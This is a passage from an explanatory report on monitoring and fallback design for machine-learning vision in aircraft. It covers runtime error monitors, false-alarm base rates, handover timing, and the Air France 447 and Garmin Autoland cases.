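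One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude lay within a normal approach. Another checked the same four picture properties that the German team used. The last checked the numbers the detector calculates just before giving its answer. During preparation, the team recorded these numbers for correct detections, sorted them into groups and set a range for every number in each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection unless all its numbers fall within the ranges of at least one group.

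The table gives results per 100 pictures. The last column shows, as a baseline, the average number of errors a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of pictures at random.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Position and attitude | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 4.1 |
| Picture properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 3.9 |
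| Inside the detector | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 8.2 |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, because together they catch nearly as many errors as the sum of what each catches alone. This is less impressive when compared with rejecting answers at random, since the first two monitors did only slightly better than that on these pictures, and the one inside the detector caught almost twice as many errors. With all three in use, 17.7% of the accepted answers were still wrong.

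The picture properties were far more useful when the team damaged the test pictures with noise, fog, blur or extra brightness. Strong noise made the detector fail on 81.6% of the pictures. The properties monitor caught all of these failures, but only because it rejected every picture. The monitor inside the detector caught fewer than 6% of the failures. The properties monitor also rejected almost every picture with light noise, although the detector handled 68% of those correctly. Both monitors missed most of the errors caused by moderate "frosted" blur, which is like the view through frosted glass. They caught 11.2 of the 38.6 errors per 100 pictures.

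Refusing to use a badly damaged picture is sensible, since such noise should be rare. But the monitors would also have withheld guidance on 41% of undamaged pictures, which is harder to accept. Dario and colleagues conclude that the resulting availability is too low for a safety-critical system. The experiment used synthetic pictures and deliberately simple monitors, so more sophisticated ones may do much better, but their developers would have to demonstrate that.

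### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can have respectable error rates and still produce alarms that are almost always false. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

(0.0001 × 0.95)/(0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

or about 1 in 527. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 1,800 during a three-minute approach, and this monitor would raise about 90 false alarms. A crew would soon ignore them. If every alarm made the aircraft abandon its approach, it would never land.

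For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the monitor then usually catches a smaller share of unfamiliar inputs. Improving the model doesn't solve this problem. If the landing detector had been wrong only once in 10,000 pictures and the three monitors' rates had stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 8,000 would have pointed to an error.

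A buyer should therefore ask for the number of false alarms per flight hour or per approach, which determines whether a crew can use the monitor. Developers leave this figure out when they quote only the share of unfamiliar inputs caught, or when they test on a set in which half the inputs are unfamiliar.

### What successive frames can improve

One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If false alarms occur independently from frame to frame, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The chance of catching three unfamiliar frames in a row is 0.95³, or 86%. If 1 group of three frames in 10,000 is unfamiliar, about 41% of alarms are real, compared with 1 in 527 when a single frame can trigger an alarm.

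The improvement depends almost entirely on false alarms being independent from frame to frame. Suppose one approach in 100 triggers the monitor in every frame because the airport has unusually pale concrete, and only the remaining false alarms are independent. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5% per frame, but now only about 1 alarm in 118 is real. Waiting for ten alarms instead of three would barely help, because the pale concrete triggers the monitor in every frame.

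Cima and colleagues distinguish a model's isolated errors, which may disappear when a few pixels change, from errors in regions where it had little training data, which tend to continue from one frame to the next. Standard filters such as the Kalman filter, which combines successive measurements into a running estimate, work best when errors are uncorrelated and average out to zero. They can remove a detection box that flickers, but if the detector places every box ten metres too far to the left, the filtered output will keep that error, and its steadiness may make it look more reliable than it is.

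Torens and colleagues suggest that a drone could hover over its landing site for a few seconds, giving the detector, which processes up to 15 frames a second, many chances to find everyone. But the detector may miss a person in grey clothes on grey concrete in every frame. A detector that misses 13% of people may therefore miss someone three times in a row more often than the 0.2% expected if misses were independent. Moving the drone a little would help more than waiting, because the view would change. Developers can measure the benefit by counting the people the detector misses throughout a whole landing, instead of multiplying its miss rate per frame.

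### Looking for errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that much research on monitors aims to detect unfamiliar inputs when it should aim to detect wrong answers, which are what endanger the system. Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error, because a model can answer correctly on an unfamiliar input and fail on one that closely resembles its training data. They also object that nobody can say exactly where familiar inputs end. For example, when they doubled the brightness of their test pictures, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, yet those pictures are neither clearly familiar nor clearly unfamiliar.

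To test how much this matters, they simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They paired each of three common collections of small pictures with nine kinds of unfamiliar data and used two networks, which gave 54 scenarios. The unfamiliar data included new classes of object, changes such as blur, and deliberate manipulation. Even when the unfamiliar pictures showed entirely new objects, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar pictures. In the other scenarios, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

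These percentages depend on how many unfamiliar pictures the test contains. There would be far fewer in service, which strengthens the argument. In the earlier example, the model is wrong on half of the rare inputs, which make up 1 in 10,000 inputs, and on 0.1% of the rest. A monitor that recognised every rare input would catch less than 5% of the model's errors.

Other researchers have adopted this view. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the inputs are familiar. Guérin and colleagues also found that preparing a monitor only on training pictures that the network had classified correctly raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no change in the share of its alarms that were real. Dario and colleagues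 prepared the monitor inside their detector the same way.

Supporters of OOD detection have three good replies. First, errors on unfamiliar inputs may be more dangerous than their number suggests, because they tend to persist, while filters can remove many scattered errors. Second, to measure how well a monitor catches errors, developers need examples of those errors with the right answers, and they have none for novel events. Third, a regulator has no test evidence for relying on answers to unfamiliar inputs, even when those answers happen to be right. Cima and colleagues therefore treat OOD detection as essential to any performance guarantee.

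Later work by Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, brings the two views closer. The monitor inside the detector did best on undamaged pictures, as Guérin's argument would suggest, but badly on heavily damaged ones, possibly because the damage also disturbed the internal numbers it relied on. The team therefore recommends rejecting clearly unfamiliar inputs first, then looking for signs of error among the rest. Guérin's original argument still holds for evaluation, so a developer should report how many wrong answers the whole system lets through, since a high score for recognising unfamiliar pictures does not measure this.

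*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check inside the model. Researchers identify the internal features a landing model relies on, and a monitor discards any answer produced without them. This could catch cases where the picture looks normal and the model answers confidently but has not found the runway. It could still miss cases where the usual features are present but belong to the wrong runway.

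### Handing control to a trusted system

Detection is useful only if something better can take over. In runtime assurance, a complex function, such as a learned component, flies the aircraft while a simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching an unsafe state. If it is, a switch gives control to a recovery function that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The safety case then rests mainly on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, and much less on the learned component.

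Cima and colleagues describe a monitor for TaxiNet, the experimental taxiing system. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that the aircraft is too far from the centreline, or if a conventional vision program's output differs greatly from the network's. It can also stop the aircraft if an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures, flags the camera image as unfamiliar. The designers did not rely on the autoencoder for safety because they did not consider it a trusted component. The trusted protection came from measuring the aircraft's position, which works even if nobody knows why the network went wrong.

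The main advantage of runtime assurance for novel events is that the monitor can detect an approaching dangerous state without having to recognise its cause. But Cima and colleagues raise several objections. A taxiing aircraft can recover simply by braking, but an aircraft in flight often has no equivalent. Recognising the danger can also be as hard as the original task. For example, a monitor that has to detect other aircraft in a camera image needs the same ability as the detector it is supposed to check. The switch also adds complexity.

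They conclude that such an arrangement cannot in general replace evidence about the learned component itself. Daedalean, which wrote the report with EASA, develops such components and so would benefit from regulators accepting that evidence. The objection is still sound for detecting traffic. It is weaker for a camera-guided landing, as long as a radio aid can reveal a wrong position and the aircraft can climb away without the camera.

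The designers must also decide whether the learned component may resume control after a handover. If it may, control could switch back and forth near the threshold. Otherwise, a single false alarm disables the component for the rest of the flight, and the monitor in the earlier calculation would raise its first false alarm after about two seconds on average.

### How long a handover takes

The recovery function must take over while recovery is still possible. For an aircraft that has to stop its descent and climb away, the height it needs is roughly

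height lost = v × (t₁ + t₂) + v²/(2a)

where v is the rate of descent, t₁ is the time until the monitor detects the problem, t₂ is the time until the fallback acts, and a is the upward acceleration during the recovery.

Suppose detection takes one second. An automatic fallback then acts after another half a second, while a pilot, who has to understand the alarm first, acts after another five seconds. Once either acts, the aircraft accelerates upwards at 1 m/s². Before that, it is descending either at the normal 3.5 m/s or at 7 m/s because the faulty guidance has steepened its approach.

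| Descent rate | Fallback | Lost before the fallback acts | Lost during recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | Automatic | 5.3 m | 6.1 m | 11.4 m |
| 3.5 m/s | Pilot | 21.0 m | 6.1 m | 27.1 m |
| 7 m/s | Automatic | 10.5 m | 24.5 m | 35.0 m |
| 7 m/s | Pilot | 42.0 m | 24.5 m | 66.5 m |

In the last case, a problem that begins 60 metres above the ground ends in a crash even though the monitor worked and the pilot responded correctly. The calculation also leaves out the several seconds the engines may need to reach full thrust. Doubling the rate of descent quadruples the height lost in the recovery itself, so a monitor that alerts only once the descent is clearly too steep may alert too late for the pilot to recover.

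Waiting for more frames makes this worse. At ten frames a second, waiting for ten frames takes one second, in which the aircraft drops seven metres in the faster descent. Designers therefore have to jointly choose the threshold, the number of frames and the lowest height at which the camera is used. According to Torens and colleagues, the industry standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269-21, offers general guidance on thresholds but lets the designer decide when and how to switch. They suggest earlier warning boundaries to allow for the time a person or recovery function needs. Their paper reports no measured times for detection, switching or recovery, so a developer of a landing system would have to supply them.

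### The pilot as fallback on Air France 447

Many proposals name the pilot as the last fallback. Air France flight 447 shows what can happen when automation correctly detects a problem but hands over to a crew that does not understand it. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its reconstruction of the accident in 2012.

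The aircraft's computers detected that the speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The co-pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began.

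The crew never identified the stall. At very low measured speeds, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The crew had much more time than in the landing example. The probes cleared within about a minute, and holding a normal pitch and thrust would have kept the aircraft flying safely. But the pilots did not understand the situation. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. The automation had flown almost all the routine cruise and returned control when its instruments were giving false readings.

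Flight 447 shows that a handover can fail even when the crew is qualified and has a few minutes to respond. One accident doesn't show how often pilots fail as a fallback, and crews of other A330s and A340s had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and continued safely. A developer who relies on the pilot should test ordinary crews in a simulator with an unexpected alarm, and measure how many recover and how long they take.

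The design of the alarm also affects how safely the crew can take over. A message such as "Camera guidance unreliable" leaves the pilot to work out what to do next. The crew has a safer starting point if the aircraft first starts a stable climb and then reports the reason. Torens and colleagues propose a warning light, a count of pictures rejected in the last 30 seconds and a continuous view from the camera. This would help a pilot who is already watching a landing site, but the count does not show whether anyone is standing on it.

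### Garmin Autoland and one specified emergency

With Garmin Autoland, the automation is the fallback for the pilot. It is designed only for emergencies in which the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself. It then chooses an airport, contacts air traffic control, flies to the airport and lands. Garmin obtained the first certification for the system in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that more than 2,500 aircraft had the system by October 2026, with only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

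That was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft Super King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. БНТ Новини's *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a Bulgarian television report, gives the operator's account. Autoland activated automatically after the loss of pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and decided to leave Autoland on. The system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver based on distance and runway length, radioed the tower that it would land in 19 minutes, and landed the plane safely at 2:20 pm. A Garmin spokesperson called it the first use of Autoland from start to finish in a real emergency.

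The trigger, loss of cabin pressure, is easy to measure, can disable a crew within a minute or so at high altitude, and calls for a response that engineers can specify in advance. But even this event differed from the one the system was designed for. Dir.bg's *Автопилотът за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса* explains that the system announced by radio that the crew was incapacitated, although both pilots were conscious throughout. The mistake caused confusion on the ground but no harm. According to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*, the operator also said that the pilots were ready to take back control if Autoland malfunctioned, a fallback that a passenger flying with an unconscious pilot would not have.

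One success in one attempt is weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with any success rate above 5%. Trust in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from its certification and testing, which were feasible because the task is narrow: the aircraft still flies normally, and only the pilot is unavailable. Autoland's landing is not evidence that a general system would cope with an emergency nobody has specified.
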